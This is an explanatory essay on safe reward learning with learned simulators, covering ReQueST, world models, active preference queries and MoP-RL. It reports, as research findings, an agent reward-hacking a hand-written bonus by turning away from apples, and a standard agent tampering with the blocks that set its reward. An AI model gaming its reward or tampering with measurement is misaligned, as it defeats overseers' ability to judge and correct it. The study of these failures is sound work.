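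The main Car Racing results all use the strict form. Leike and Reddy show a set of its clips made with a fully trained reward model. In the high-reward clip, the car drives along the road and takes a bend. In the low-reward clip, it leaves the road as fast as it can. The clip that maximises uncertainty shows the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. The novelty clip shows a stationary car, because nearly all the clips labelled so far show a moving one.

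The repairs also limit where queries can go. In the navigation test, a query was a single step, and the search could place its end anywhere in the square, even inside the trap. The method worked there because of this freedom, and Reddy and colleagues did not expect the strict form to succeed on that task. On Car Racing, every clip begins somewhere that appears in the recordings and goes only where a car can drive in a second and a half. That is enough to reach the grass, which lies beside the road everywhere, but it would not be enough to reach a hazard far from any recorded driving. Car Racing therefore does not test the freedom to place queries anywhere, which was ReQueST's most striking ability in the navigation test.

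### How well the car drove

The main comparison changes only the source of the clips. The two baselines, one reward-seeking and one random, are the same as in the navigation test, and both show the user real driving. ReQueST and the baselines use the same labels, the same type of reward model and the same planner after training. The comparison measures the true reward that each finished agent collects.

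In Leike and Reddy's chart, ReQueST peaks near 1,700, while both baselines stay under 1,000. Each curve averages only three runs with different random seeds, and its highest point overstates typical performance, but a gap of 700 points corresponds to 70 patches of road, or a quarter of a 280-patch lap. The agent was still far from the best possible driving. If the two teams' versions of the game are comparable, ReQueST collected about 60% of the reward that Kazantzidis and colleagues' algorithm collected using the true reward function.

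This result is stronger in one respect than the one from the navigation test, where ReQueST's advantage disappeared when the agent started from the same place in training and in the test. On Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues kept the starting conditions identical throughout, and ReQueST still outperformed the baselines. They attribute this to the baselines' clips, which were too similar and rarely showed the car off the road, so the reward models could not reliably distinguish the three kinds of step. A trap in a far corner doesn't matter to an agent that never goes there, but every bend brings the car close to the edge of the road, so a car whose reward model is inaccurate about grass loses points even in ordinary driving.

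If the baselines rarely left the road while they produced their clips, ReQueST can't have prevented many off-road trips by imagining its clips instead. The test shows that the reward model learned more from imagined clips, but it doesn't measure how much harm ReQueST avoided by imagining them.

Another baseline used the learned simulator but drove at random in it instead of searching for informative clips. ReQueST mostly learned faster than this baseline on the digits and the navigation task, and on Car Racing it also ended up clearly better. Driving at random in a simulator apparently produces much the same uninformative clips as driving at random in the real game. The simulator helps because a program can search in it, and that search is the main reason the questions are informative.

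Reddy and colleagues tested which queries mattered by rerunning the method without each of the four acquisition functions in turn. On Car Racing, performance fell most without the low-reward queries, which show the car heading for the grass.

Examples of grass matter so much for the score probably because a new patch of road earns 10 points, while a step on grass loses only one. If the reward model gives a step on grass a 10% chance of being new road and a 90% chance of being unsafe, the predicted reward is $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-1) = +0.1$, so the planner would drive onto the grass rather than stand still. The predicted reward turns negative only when the chance of new road is below one in eleven, and the model needs many labelled examples of grass to get it that low. Without them, the car drives onto grass to reach new patches that aren't there.

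The results differed on the other tasks. In the navigation test, removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance, but removing any one of the other query types did not. On the digits, the novelty queries helped at first but later hurt performance, because they kept producing images that looked like digits the user had already labelled. Low-reward queries may matter most where danger is common but rarely appears in the recordings and demonstrations, though with only three tasks this is a guess.

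### Who labelled the imagined frames

Reddy and colleagues use simulated users, who label trajectories with a ground-truth reward function. In the navigation test, this only means checking which of the two regions, if any, a position is in.

The game checks whether the car has reached a new patch by comparing the car's location with its own list of patches and visits. A frame from the learned simulator is a picture that the decoder has drawn from 32 numbers, with no car position, track or list behind it. Kazantzidis and colleagues used real people because, they argue, the game's own reward function does not apply to such frames and so can't stand in for a person.

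Kazantzidis and colleagues, who rebuilt the method, describe the synthetic oracle in the code release, *ReQueST*, as a reward model that Reddy and colleagues had trained on many real demonstrations, some by an expert and some random. So the labels on imagined frames came from a neural network that had learned to recognise new road, old road and grass from real driving.

This fits with how Reddy and colleagues estimated the best achievable score. They gave their planner a reward model trained on 100 expert trajectories and 100 random ones, with balanced numbers of good, unsafe and neutral steps. The simulated user was very likely this same model, though they do not say so. If it was, the Car Racing test measures how quickly one network can learn to reproduce another's labels from well-chosen queries, and the supposed upper bound is the planner's score with the simulated user's own reward model.

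That is still useful to measure, because an active learner that can't copy a consistent teacher is unlikely to do well with a person. And if the game labelled the baselines' real clips, the baselines had a more accurate teacher than ReQueST and still performed worse.

But it leaves open whether a person could have answered the questions. The label "new road" is the hardest one to give. In 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues used a real person as the user and reported that the patches are barely visible in imagined frames, so their labeller had to infer new road from clues such as whether the car was accelerating. A network trained on thousands of labelled steps may pick up regularities that a person wouldn't notice. It also labels every frame, however strange, and doesn't tire over a 50-step clip.

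### The sweep over λ

Who labels the data also affects how to interpret the experiment in which Reddy and colleagues varied $\lambda$. An intermediate value worked best on the digits, so asking about slightly unrealistic images was useful. The navigation test required a low value. On Car Racing, the strict form, $\lambda = \infty$, gave the best driving.

Reddy and colleagues offer two reasons for the Car Racing result. The agent faces the same kinds of situations in testing as in training, so strange clips teach it little it will need. Strange clips can also be hard for the user to interpret and label.

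The first reason is convincing. On the digits, by contrast, they trained on images of 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4, so a query unlike the training images could show exactly what the agent would face. The second reason needs qualifying because the user here was a program. A person who sees a car merging into the kerb can decline to answer, and Kazantzidis and colleagues gave their labeller a button for this, but the simulated user had no comparable option. If it was a network trained on real frames, an unrealistic frame was unlike anything in its training data, and it could easily have given the wrong label. Some of the damage from low $\lambda$ may therefore come from bad labels rather than uninformative clips.

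People would probably prefer realistic clips too, so the recommendation to stay close to the simulator's predictions is likely to hold for them. But a sweep with a simulated user can't show how much realism a person needs. A person might easily label an image that would confuse the network, such as a car on grass of a slightly wrong shade. They might also give up on a clip that is too blurred to show where one patch ends, even if the network labels it without difficulty.

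### What leaving the road costs

Take a step that has a 20% chance of reaching new road and an 80% chance of ending on the grass. Under the Car Racing rewards, its predicted reward is

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-1) = +1.2$$

and under the rewards of the navigation test it is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-10) = -7.8$$

The planner prefers this step to standing still in the first case and avoids it in the second. If new road and grass are the only possible outcomes, the Car Racing planner accepts a step as long as the chance of grass is below 10 in 11, or about 91%. With the rewards from the navigation test, it would refuse any step where that chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The same reward model trained on the same labels can therefore lead to reckless or timid driving, depending on two numbers that the researchers set by hand.

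This makes "unsafe" a rather strong word for the grass in the Car Racing test. Leaving the road is a mild drawback that the agent should often accept. Even the algorithm that Kazantzidis and colleagues trained on the true reward sometimes drove on the grass after training, which they attributed to its objective of maximising the return rather than avoiding grass.

The reported score has the same weakness. A car that covers 170 patches and never leaves the road scores 1,700. A car that covers 200 patches but spends 300 of its 1,000 steps on the grass gets the same score, though it would be unfit for any real road, while the first car is only a bit slow. For the navigation test, Reddy and colleagues reported how often the agent crashed and how many unsafe states the reward model recognised. For Car Racing they reported only the true reward, so only the navigation test supports their claims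 about learning unsafe states safely and catching reward hacking before deployment.

Two results suggest indirectly that the Car Racing agent learned what grass is, though neither measures how often it drove off the road. In the ablation, clips of the car leaving the road improved the final agent, which would be unlikely if the reward model had learned nothing from them. An agent that scores 1,700 must also have spent a good part of the episode on the road, because it earns points only there.

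Reddy and colleagues also don't report how many off-road steps were in the random driving they recorded for the simulator. If they recorded all 10,000 episodes of the original recipe, an average of only five off-road steps per episode would total 50,000, about as many as the standard algorithm of Kazantzidis and colleagues needed to learn the whole task by trial and error. The real average could be lower, since random driving apparently seldom took the baselines off the road, but then the simulator had few examples of grass to learn from, relative to its size. For a single task, ReQueST quite possibly saved no off-road driving on Car Racing, and the test cannot rule this out.

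The mild penalty is the easiest of these problems to fix. The labels contain no reward values, so a developer who wants a more careful car can change −1 to −10 and plan again without asking the user anything. In the example above, the step would then be worth $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-10) = -6$, and the planner would avoid it. The labels might fit the new purpose less well, because the high-reward and low-reward searches used the old values to choose their clips. A heavier penalty also makes staying stationary more attractive, since that always scores 0. The reward model would then have to be more certain about a bend before the car would drive into it.

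## ReQueST in a 3D world with paid contractors

In the Car Racing test, a program answered all the questions, so it remained unclear whether people could. In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues used paid contractors throughout. The contractors recorded the data for the simulator by exploring the environment themselves, with instructions to stay out of danger, whereas the Car Racing data came from random driving. They also judged the imagined clips. The agent saw a 3D scene from its own viewpoint instead of a flat track from above.

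### Apples, a cliff and two red blocks

The agent moves around an arena with three apples. Two lie in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. At each step it receives a colour image of 96 × 72 pixels and chooses how far to move forwards or backwards and how far to turn. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate, or after 900 steps (about 15 seconds). The agent's starting point, the positions of the two apples in the open and the colours of the walls and floor vary between episodes.

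In the cliff variant, the arena has no walls, and a fall ends the episode. The other variant has walls and two red blocks that the agent must not touch. The distance between the blocks sets the reward that an ordinary learning agent receives. They stand about one metre apart for a reward of 0, and $r$ metres further apart for a reward of $r$. An agent that pushes them apart therefore raises its reward without eating anything. One block returns to its proper place at the next step, but moving the other makes the rewards wrong for the rest of the episode. This variant is a simple model of tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that measures its success.

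Each variant has three sizes. In a larger arena, the edge or the blocks are further from the apples, so the task is easier.

### 160 hours of careful exploring

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering the agent with a keyboard. Together they made 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames. They were told to explore rather than collect as many apples as possible. This meant visiting the gate, the middle and the edges, looking at things from many angles, and eating the apples in some recordings but ignoring them in others. They were also told never to fall off or touch a block. A key is either up or down, so the software randomly varied the size of each movement to give the simulator examples of small and large ones.

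At 15 seconds each, 15,000 recordings contain at most 63 hours of play, so more than half of the 160 paid hours went on something else. The work was dull, and some contractors left the agent standing still for much of a recording or walked it in a straight line. The researchers counted key presses to check that such recordings were not too common. The 160 hours seem to cover only one simulator, and the researchers trained six, one for each combination of danger and arena size.

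The simulator has 50 million adjustable parameters, about ten times as many as the 2018 design behind the Car Racing test. Training took two weeks on eight graphics processors. It penalised errors up to 150 steps ahead, which helped long clips stay coherent. The simulator had no information about what lay outside the agent's view, so if the first frame did not show the red blocks, it put blocks in arbitrary places. The researchers therefore always started the agent where it could see them.

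### Drawing a reward

Instead of the labels good, unsafe and neutral, the contractors drew reward sketches. A reward sketch is a curve over a clip whose height at each moment says how well the agent is doing. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, introduced the technique for robots that handle objects. Their reward model scored old recordings of other tasks, so that a robot could learn a new task from them without more practice. Rahtz and colleagues used sketches on imagined clips of 50 frames. Moving the mouse along the sketching area plays the clip forwards or backwards, and holding the button down draws the curve. The instructions fixed the heights:

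| What the frame shows | Height |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| Apple far away | 2.5 |
| Apple close | 5 |
| Apple closer | 7.5 |
| Apple very close | 10 |
| Too near the edge or a red block | −10 |
| Picture too blurred to understand | 0 |

The program rescales these heights to between −1 and 1 and fits the reward model to them, one frame at a time. In principle, a sketch can show how bad something is, which ReQueST's original labels could not. But the instructions ruled out values between 0 and −10, so the sketches still had only one level of danger.

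The contractors applied a scoring rule that the researchers had written, and a single contractor drew all the sketches in each round. The test shows that a person can pass on such a rule by judging imperfect imagined clips, but it leaves open whether sketches would reveal what a user wants when nobody has written it down.

The rule for blurred frames is practical because contractors have to draw something, but it trains the reward model to treat blur as neutral. If the simulator's images blur as the agent nears the edge, the planner may rate going there as harmless.

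The sketching took two rounds. In the first, the contractor judged 500 clips of random movement. In the second, the program searched for 100 clips with the highest predicted reward and 100 with the lowest, starting each from a recorded frame and adjusting only the actions, as in the strict form on Car Racing. Rahtz and colleagues report that the rounds took eight hours and two hours. They also say that a sketch takes about 90 seconds, but at that rate 700 sketches would take 17.5 hours, not 10. On either figure, the reward model needed far less human time than the simulator.

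### A bonus the researchers wrote by hand

These sketches reward being near an apple, and an apple disappears when the agent eats it, so the best behaviour under the sketches alone is to walk up to an apple and stay there. The reward model takes one frame at a time as input, so it can't detect eating, which is a change between frames. Rahtz and colleagues wrote a rule that gives the agent a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reaches 0.7 or more and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps.

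The planner looks 100 steps ahead and multiplies each later reward by another factor of 0.99, so standing right beside an apple for a whole plan earns at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,k-1} \approx 63$$

and the bonus makes eating worth more. But the same sum limits the penalty for danger, since 100 steps at −1 cost only 63. A plan that eats an apple at step 20 collects about 83 for it. If the agent spent the remaining 80 steps right at the edge, it would lose about 45, and the planner would still prefer this to a safe plan that earns nothing. The contractors' sketches taught the agent that the edge is bad, but a number chosen by the researchers decided how much time there an apple was worth.

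The bonus also led to reward hacking. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple and turned sharply away, so that the apple left its view and the predicted reward dropped just as if the agent had eaten the apple. It could then turn back and do the same thing again. The researchers describe this as an example of how hard it is to write even a small part of a reward function correctly.

Because gradients can't pass through such a rule, the planner drew its 128 candidate action sequences at random. In each one, the agent turned left or right for a random number of steps and then walked straight ahead, so planning amounted to choosing a direction.

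### Results at the cliff edge

The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A randomly moving agent ate one and fell off in about half of its test episodes. The standard reinforcement-learning agent, which received the true reward, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times during training. Depending on the arena, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than the standard agent, counting the contractors' falls. Once trained, the ReQueST agent fell very rarely.

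With three-way labels instead of sketches, the ReQueST agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Contractors labelled a frame as good only when the agent ate an apple, which happened in only about 10 of the 500 random clips. A sketch gives the reward model something to learn from in every frame with an apple in view. But the comparison may overstate the benefit of sketches. Rahtz and colleagues say that the baselines did not use the hand-written bonus, and if that includes the agent trained on labels, part of the difference comes from the bonus.

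The standard agent is also a weak baseline for safety, because only a penalty for falling discouraged it from taking risks. An agent that copies careful people would be a harder test. The researchers could have had the same contractors record demonstrations for one, but they argued against copying without testing it.

### Results with the blocks

In the block variant, the standard agent hardly collected any apples. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward at the maximum until the episode ended and masked any reward from eating apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. It touched the blocks more often than the ReQueST agent in the cliff variant fell off the cliff, mainly in the small arenas, where the blocks can stand between the agent and the apples.

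ReQueST's agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, because its reward comes from the model fitted to the sketches. For this agent the blocks are obstacles, like the cliff. The two agents did behave differently, but that isn't evidence that ReQueST's agent resists an incentive to tamper. Exploiting the reward model would be closer to tampering, and the agent did something close to that when it turned away from apples to collect the bonus. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that a reward learned from people's judgements can replace a signal the agent is able to corrupt, if people can recognise interference when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues add that future systems might tamper in ways people can't recognise.

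### How much data the method needs

The researchers repeated the training with less data. For the simulator, they used up to 100,000 computer-generated recordings of random movement, so little can be learned from these runs about how much careful exploration by humans helps. The prediction error fell smoothly with more data, roughly as a power law, with no threshold below which the simulator suddenly became useless. Even the simulator trained on the most data had visible faults, such as apples that flickered in and out of existence. The researchers concluded that the network's design was probably limiting its performance.

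The reward model needed much less. The agent stopped improving after about 250 sketches, so about a third of the sketches the contractor drew would have been enough. The agent's failures often came from flaws in the simulator's predicted images. If an apple shimmered in them, the predicted reward fluctuated too. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that such flaws caused most of the reward model's mistakes, so a better simulator should also improve the reward model.

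Removing the unsafe recordings made no significant difference to safety, and the table of heights suggests why. Contractors gave −10 for getting too close to the edge, and the safe recordings still contained many approaches to it, so the reward model could learn to penalize being near the edge without any examples of falls.

### The contractors' falls

All the unsafe events in ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while recording. Dividing the standard agent's 900 falls by the factors of 3 and 20 gives between 45 and 300 falls by contractors, or falls in 0.3 to 2% of the recordings. This is a rough estimate, because the standard agent's total depended on the arena. Rahtz and colleagues admit they did not try very hard to prevent these mistakes. They suggest paying people to be more careful, or recording people who already do the task for other reasons, which would add no new accidents.

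Paying people to take care seems sensible. Recordings of existing work would be safer to collect, but they would contain fewer of the near misses that the reward model needs, because people doing an ordinary job on a cliff top stay away from the edge. The contractors went to the edges because they were instructed to, so that the simulator would cover those areas.

The count also leaves out any accidents during tuning. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped to evaluate the agent inside the simulator before deployment, but the simulator did not stay coherent and accurate for long enough. They also tried to choose the reward model's settings by its error on held-out sketches, but this error predicted performance poorly. So they chose the settings by running the agent in the real environment, which they say would not be possible for a real task. An agent with a badly tuned reward model can fall off during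 these runs. The standard agent's total also excludes its tuning runs, so the comparison may still be fair. But the claim that training comes close to zero unsafe events depends on developers being able to tune the reward model without running the agent in the real environment.

### Learned simulators since 2022

Rahtz and colleagues expected progress in image generation to help, and learned simulators have improved greatly. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of play by contractors. A person playing inside the simulator completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator tested. Dreamer 4 runs in real time on one graphics processor at 640 × 360 resolution. It still uses only the last 9.6 seconds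 of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause.

The test with a human player is the most relevant to ReQueST, because someone who can build a wall in a simulator can probably also judge a clip from it. Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent entirely inside Dreamer 4, with no practice in the real game. The agent found a diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes, in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe, an easier goal on the way, in over 90%.

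Total training data has grown, but the part that requires a person to operate the agent need not grow with it. When Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 all the video but the key presses for only 100 hours of it, the simulator kept most of its accuracy in predicting the effects of actions. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's *V-JEPA 2* on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including failures. Using the model, arms in two laboratories absent from those recordings picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials. For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues' contractors recorded up to 63 hours of play for a single arena.

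Brute-force planning takes more computation now that simulators produce better pictures. Rahtz and colleagues' planner predicts $128 \times 100 = 12{,}800$ frames for each plan. Dreamer 4 produces 21 frames per second on one processor, so it would need about ten minutes per plan if it generated the sequences one after another. Hafner and colleagues trained a policy in the simulator instead. V-JEPA 2 predicts a compressed description of the scene rather than pictures, but it still took 16 seconds to choose each action while looking only one action ahead. Assran and colleagues report that its errors accumulate over longer predictions.

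Driving has moved closest to real use. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in a learned simulator at the company comma.ai and deployed the policy in a driver-assistance system on real roads. The simulator learned from up to 400,000 one-minute recordings of driving, about 6,700 hours. When they commanded the simulated car to drift half a metre to one side, it drifted less far than that. This is a safety concern because a planner that relied on the simulator would underestimate how far a mistake takes the car.

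Several driving simulators from 2026 produce longer and fuller scenes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows 45-second videos from seven cameras at once, and *M4World* (2026) aims for one-minute clips. Training can still use much shorter clips. In *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy practises on 100,000 imagined three-second episodes, then improves further in CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. *HelloWorld* (2026) explains why long runs are difficult. Once the simulated car leaves the recorded route, the driving program reacts to generated images and the simulator continues from its own earlier output, so both move further from the recordings. This matters most for unsafe behaviour because, as *ZYT-World* (2026) points out, road tests rarely capture dangerous events.

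### Where the newer agents get their rewards

None of the three systems from 2025 learned its reward from a user's judgements. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's reward model on events that the game had logged, such as the player obtaining an item. V-JEPA 2 has no reward model. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner picks actions whose predicted result resembles it. Goff and colleagues trained their policy to drive as people do. A picture can show a robot where to put a cup, but it can't show that the robot should keep away from someone's hand on the way. A log of game events contains only what the game's programmers decided to record.

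People mostly develop driving simulators for purposes other than having users judge imagined driving. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), lists three uses for modelling driver behaviour: training policies, testing them and generating extra data. *RENEW* (2026) collects human preferences between clips, but uses them to correct the simulator's predictions rather than to learn what the agent should do. Such corrections could complement ReQueST, since Rahtz and colleagues attributed most of their reward model's mistakes to the simulator.

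The exception is Kazantzidis and colleagues, who in 2026 learned a reward from a person's judgements of imagined driving, but their simulator had the same 2018 design that Reddy and colleagues had used on Car Racing. So it is still unclear whether people would give better answers in a simulator like Dreamer 4. V-JEPA 2 would be harder to use for this, because it predicts compressed descriptions, which another network must turn back into pictures before a user can judge them.

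## Asking for comparisons: a driving simulator and MoP-RL

ReQueST asks the user to label every step of a clip, and the contractors in the 3D test drew a curve over each one. Choosing the better of two clips is less work. It can also show which of two faults the user minds less, such as leaving the lane or passing close to another car, which the labels good, unsafe and neutral can't express. The standard preference loop already uses such choices, but it only shows behaviour that the agent has carried out. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), published two years before ReQueST, removed this restriction in a simulated driving task. Its program generates both clips and looks for the pair where the user's choice will narrow down their reward function the most.

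They didn't need a learned simulator because the program contained the exact rules by which the cars move. Every invented clip was therefore physically possible, and they didn't have to record any driving first.

### A reward with four unknown numbers

The program summarises each trajectory $\tau$ as a short list of features $\phi(\tau)$. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, who continued this work, used four features for driving: keeping to the lane, speed, a straight heading and distance from other vehicles. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

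$$R(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k\,\phi_k(\tau)$$

so the program only has to learn the four weights $w_k$. Doubling all the weights would rank trajectories in the same order, so it considers only weight vectors of length 1 or less.

The program doesn't settle on one set of weights. It keeps a probability distribution over all of them, in practice a sample of 1,000 weight vectors, and updates it after every answer by Bayes' rule:

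$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid w)\,p(w)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each answer. Suppose only two sets of weights are possible and the program assigns each a probability of 50%. The first puts 0.8 on keeping to the lane and 0.2 on distance from other cars, and the second reverses these numbers. In clip A the car stays in its lane but passes close to another car, and in clip B it swerves out of the lane to keep its distance. If A scores 3 higher on lane-keeping and 3 lower on distance, A has an advantage of $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1.8$ under the first weights, so the user would pick it with a probability of 86%. Under the second weights, the probability is 14%. When the user picks A, the program raises the probability of the first weights from 50% to 86%, and a second answer of the same kind would raise it to 97%.

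### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose each pair by volume removal. One can picture the possible weights as a solid ball, from which each answer cuts away the weights that predicted it badly. The program doesn't know which answer it will get, so it looks for the pair that removes a lot in either case:

$$\max_{A,\,B}\ \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(A \mid w)\big],\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(B \mid w)\big]\Big\}$$

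If the current beliefs give A a 90% chance, answer A removes only 10% of the volume, and the pair scores 0.1. The amounts removed by the two answers always add up to 1, so the highest score is 0.5, when both answers are equally likely under those beliefs. The search varies the starting state, the other vehicle's actions and the actions of the user's car in each clip, so a question can set up the traffic situation as well as the two responses to it.

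Computing the best whole sequence of questions is intractable, so the program picks one question at a time. Sadigh and colleagues proved that with $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions as the best possible strategy, the program removes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the volume that strategy would remove. To reach 95%, it needs about three times as many questions.

In the driving simulator, the method found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't synthesise them. Sadigh and colleagues then ran a user study and found that the participants' learned preferences were similar. Bıyık and Sadigh found the same with ten people who answered 150 comparisons each. After 70 comparisons, the learned reward produced safe and sensible driving, though only in one scenario where the speed was fixed and the program controlled the steering.

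Two of the ten users differed from the rest. One preferred collisions to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable if the car kept its speed. The method recorded these preferences with more uncertainty but otherwise treated them like any others, which is the disadvantage of learning trade-offs from the user. A weighted sum is a soft constraint, so enough speed can make up for any closeness to another car. The method also can't learn about anything outside the chosen features, so if none of them describes the road surface, comparisons can't teach the car to slow down on ice.

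### What batches save

Finding one pair by this method took 79.2 seconds on the driving task, so a user answering 150 comparisons would spend 3.3 hours just waiting for questions. Bıyık and Sadigh instead generated ten questions at a time, which cut the average to about 5.5 seconds per question, or 14 minutes for all 150.

The ten highest-scoring pairs would often be near copies of one another, so the program has to choose a more varied set. In the best of the four versions tested, it takes the 200 highest-scoring pairs from a pool of 500,000, finds the two that are most alike, discards the one whose answer is less uncertain, and repeats this until ten remain.

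The drawback is that the program chooses all ten questions before it has the answer to any of them. On a simple artificial system, the batch method needed more questions than choosing them one at a time, though fewer than choosing them at random. On two of the other tasks, the one-at-a-time method did worse, probably because its search got stuck. Some of the time saved comes from the ready-made pool, which the one-at-a-time method didn't use. Bıyık and Sadigh concede this, but point out that the one-at-a-time method would still have to recompute its estimate of the reward function after every answer.

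### Why identical clips got the top score

In 2019, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the user the same clip twice achieves the highest possible score under volume removal. Whatever the user's reward, each answer has a probability of one half and so appears to remove half the volume. But it reduces the belief in every set of weights by the same factor, so the program learns nothing. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the method worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck on some other pair before it found this one. The flaw also weakens the method's theoretical guarantee, which covers the amount of volume removed rather than how much the program learns.

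Pairs that are merely similar cause the same trouble. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast it should move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To halve that range, volume removal has the robot ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, two speeds that nobody could tell apart.

Their replacement is information gain, the amount by which the program expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward. For $M$ equally plausible reward functions, let $P_i$ be the probability with which the $i$th predicts that the user picks clip A, and $\bar P$ the average of these probabilities. Then

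$$I = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(P_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit for a coin toss. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the user's own uncertainty, averaged over the rewards they might have. The same formula, applied to three labels instead of two clips, gives ReQueST's disagreement score in bits instead of nats.

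Suppose there are four equally plausible reward models and two possible questions, each asking the user to choose between two clips. In the first question, one clip shows the car staying in its lane and passing close to another car, and the other shows it driving onto the verge to keep its distance. Two of the models predict with 95% confidence that the user will pick the first clip, and the other two predict the second with the same confidence. In the second question, the car drives at nearly the same speed in both clips, and all four models give each clip a 50% chance of being picked.

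| | Models disagree | All find it a toss-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the first clip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Volume-removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Program's uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| User's average uncertainty | 0.29 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |

Volume removal scores the two questions equally. If, in the first question, the user picks the car that stays in its lane, the belief in each of the two models that predicted this rises from 25% to 47.5%, and in each of the other two it falls to 2.5%. Asking the second question instead leaves all four at 25%.

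Information gain takes no more computation than volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues found that users considered information gain's questions easier, both in simulations and in a study with a Fetch robot, and that it learned faster in simulation. In the formula, though, a question is easy if the two clips have very different returns under each plausible reward. The formula doesn't include whether the user can make out what happens in the clips, which matters when a learned simulator draws them.

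Bıyık and colleagues also let the user answer "about equal", and they added a stopping rule. The developer sets a threshold for each question, and the program stops when no question's information gain exceeds its threshold. In ReQueST, the user decides when to stop. The rule can save effort, but it doesn't show that the learned reward is safe. If all the plausible rewards lack the same important feature, the program will run out of informative questions and stop without adding it.

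Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) later extended the approach beyond driving to home robots and leg exoskeletons. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) still models the reward as a weighted sum of given features.

### MoP-RL: discarded plans become questions

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, dropped both assumptions. Their method, MoP-RL, learns the dynamics from recorded behaviour, and its reward model is a neural network that doesn't depend on a weighted sum of features. MoP-RL plans by model-predictive control, like ReQueST, but searches for the best plan with the cross-entropy method, which works in rounds:

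1. Draw many sequences of actions from a bell curve.
2. Score each sequence by its predicted reward in the learned simulator.
3. Keep the best sequences, called the elites.
4. Move the bell curve to the average of the elites and set its width to their spread, then draw again.

After the last round, the agent carries out the first action of the average elite sequence. By then the planner has generated and discarded many imagined trajectories, and MoP-RL uses them to build questions for the user. At one random moment in each episode, it saves some elites from the last round and some rejects from the earlier rounds. The elites show what the reward model currently rates highest, so the user can correct it if that behaviour is bad. The rejects add variety, since the elites alone may be too similar to compare. From the saved trajectories, MoP-RL picks the pairs with the highest information gain,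 using an ensemble of reward models as its set of plausible rewards.

Generating these clips takes no extra computation, whereas ReQueST runs a separate gradient search for every query. But each clip starts from a state the agent has reached, so MoP-RL cannot start one beside a distant trap the way ReQueST did in the navigation test.

Liu and colleagues name two differences from ReQueST. The first is that MoP-RL uses the reward learned so far to produce its questions, though ReQueST's searches for high and low reward also use the current model. The second is that ReQueST's user has to label every state, which they say is much more work than choosing between two trajectories. Labelling is more work, but 50 three-way labels can carry up to 79 bits of information, while a choice between two clips carries at most 1. The real figure for labels is lower, because neighbouring steps usually get the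 same label. A comparison also doesn't show which part of the clip the user objected to.

A third difference, which matters more for safety, is that MoP-RL's agent acts in the real environment while its reward model is still being trained, whereas ReQueST's agent stays out until the user is satisfied with the reward model. MoP-RL's planner also adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Asking the user about imagined clips is safe, but the agent may still carry out a bad plan before the user can reject it.

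### Ranking demonstrations by their noise

MoP-RL can also learn something about the reward before it asks a person any questions. It takes a few human demonstrations, which need not be good, and trains a copy of the demonstrator by behaviour cloning. The copy then acts in the learned simulator, where the program replaces a certain share of its actions with random ones. For each pair of runs from the same starting state, the program automatically records a preference for the run with the smaller share of random actions. It also ranks the original demonstrations above all the copy's runs.

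The technique comes from D-REX, an earlier method that carried out the noisy runs in the real environment. On a road, this would mean letting a car steer partly at random. In the simulator, random steering does no harm and should produce many examples of the car leaving the road, all ranked below competent driving. The ranking assumes that random actions make behaviour worse. This is reasonable for steering, but it would also train the reward model to reward the demonstrator's bad habits.

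### How many runs MoP-RL needed

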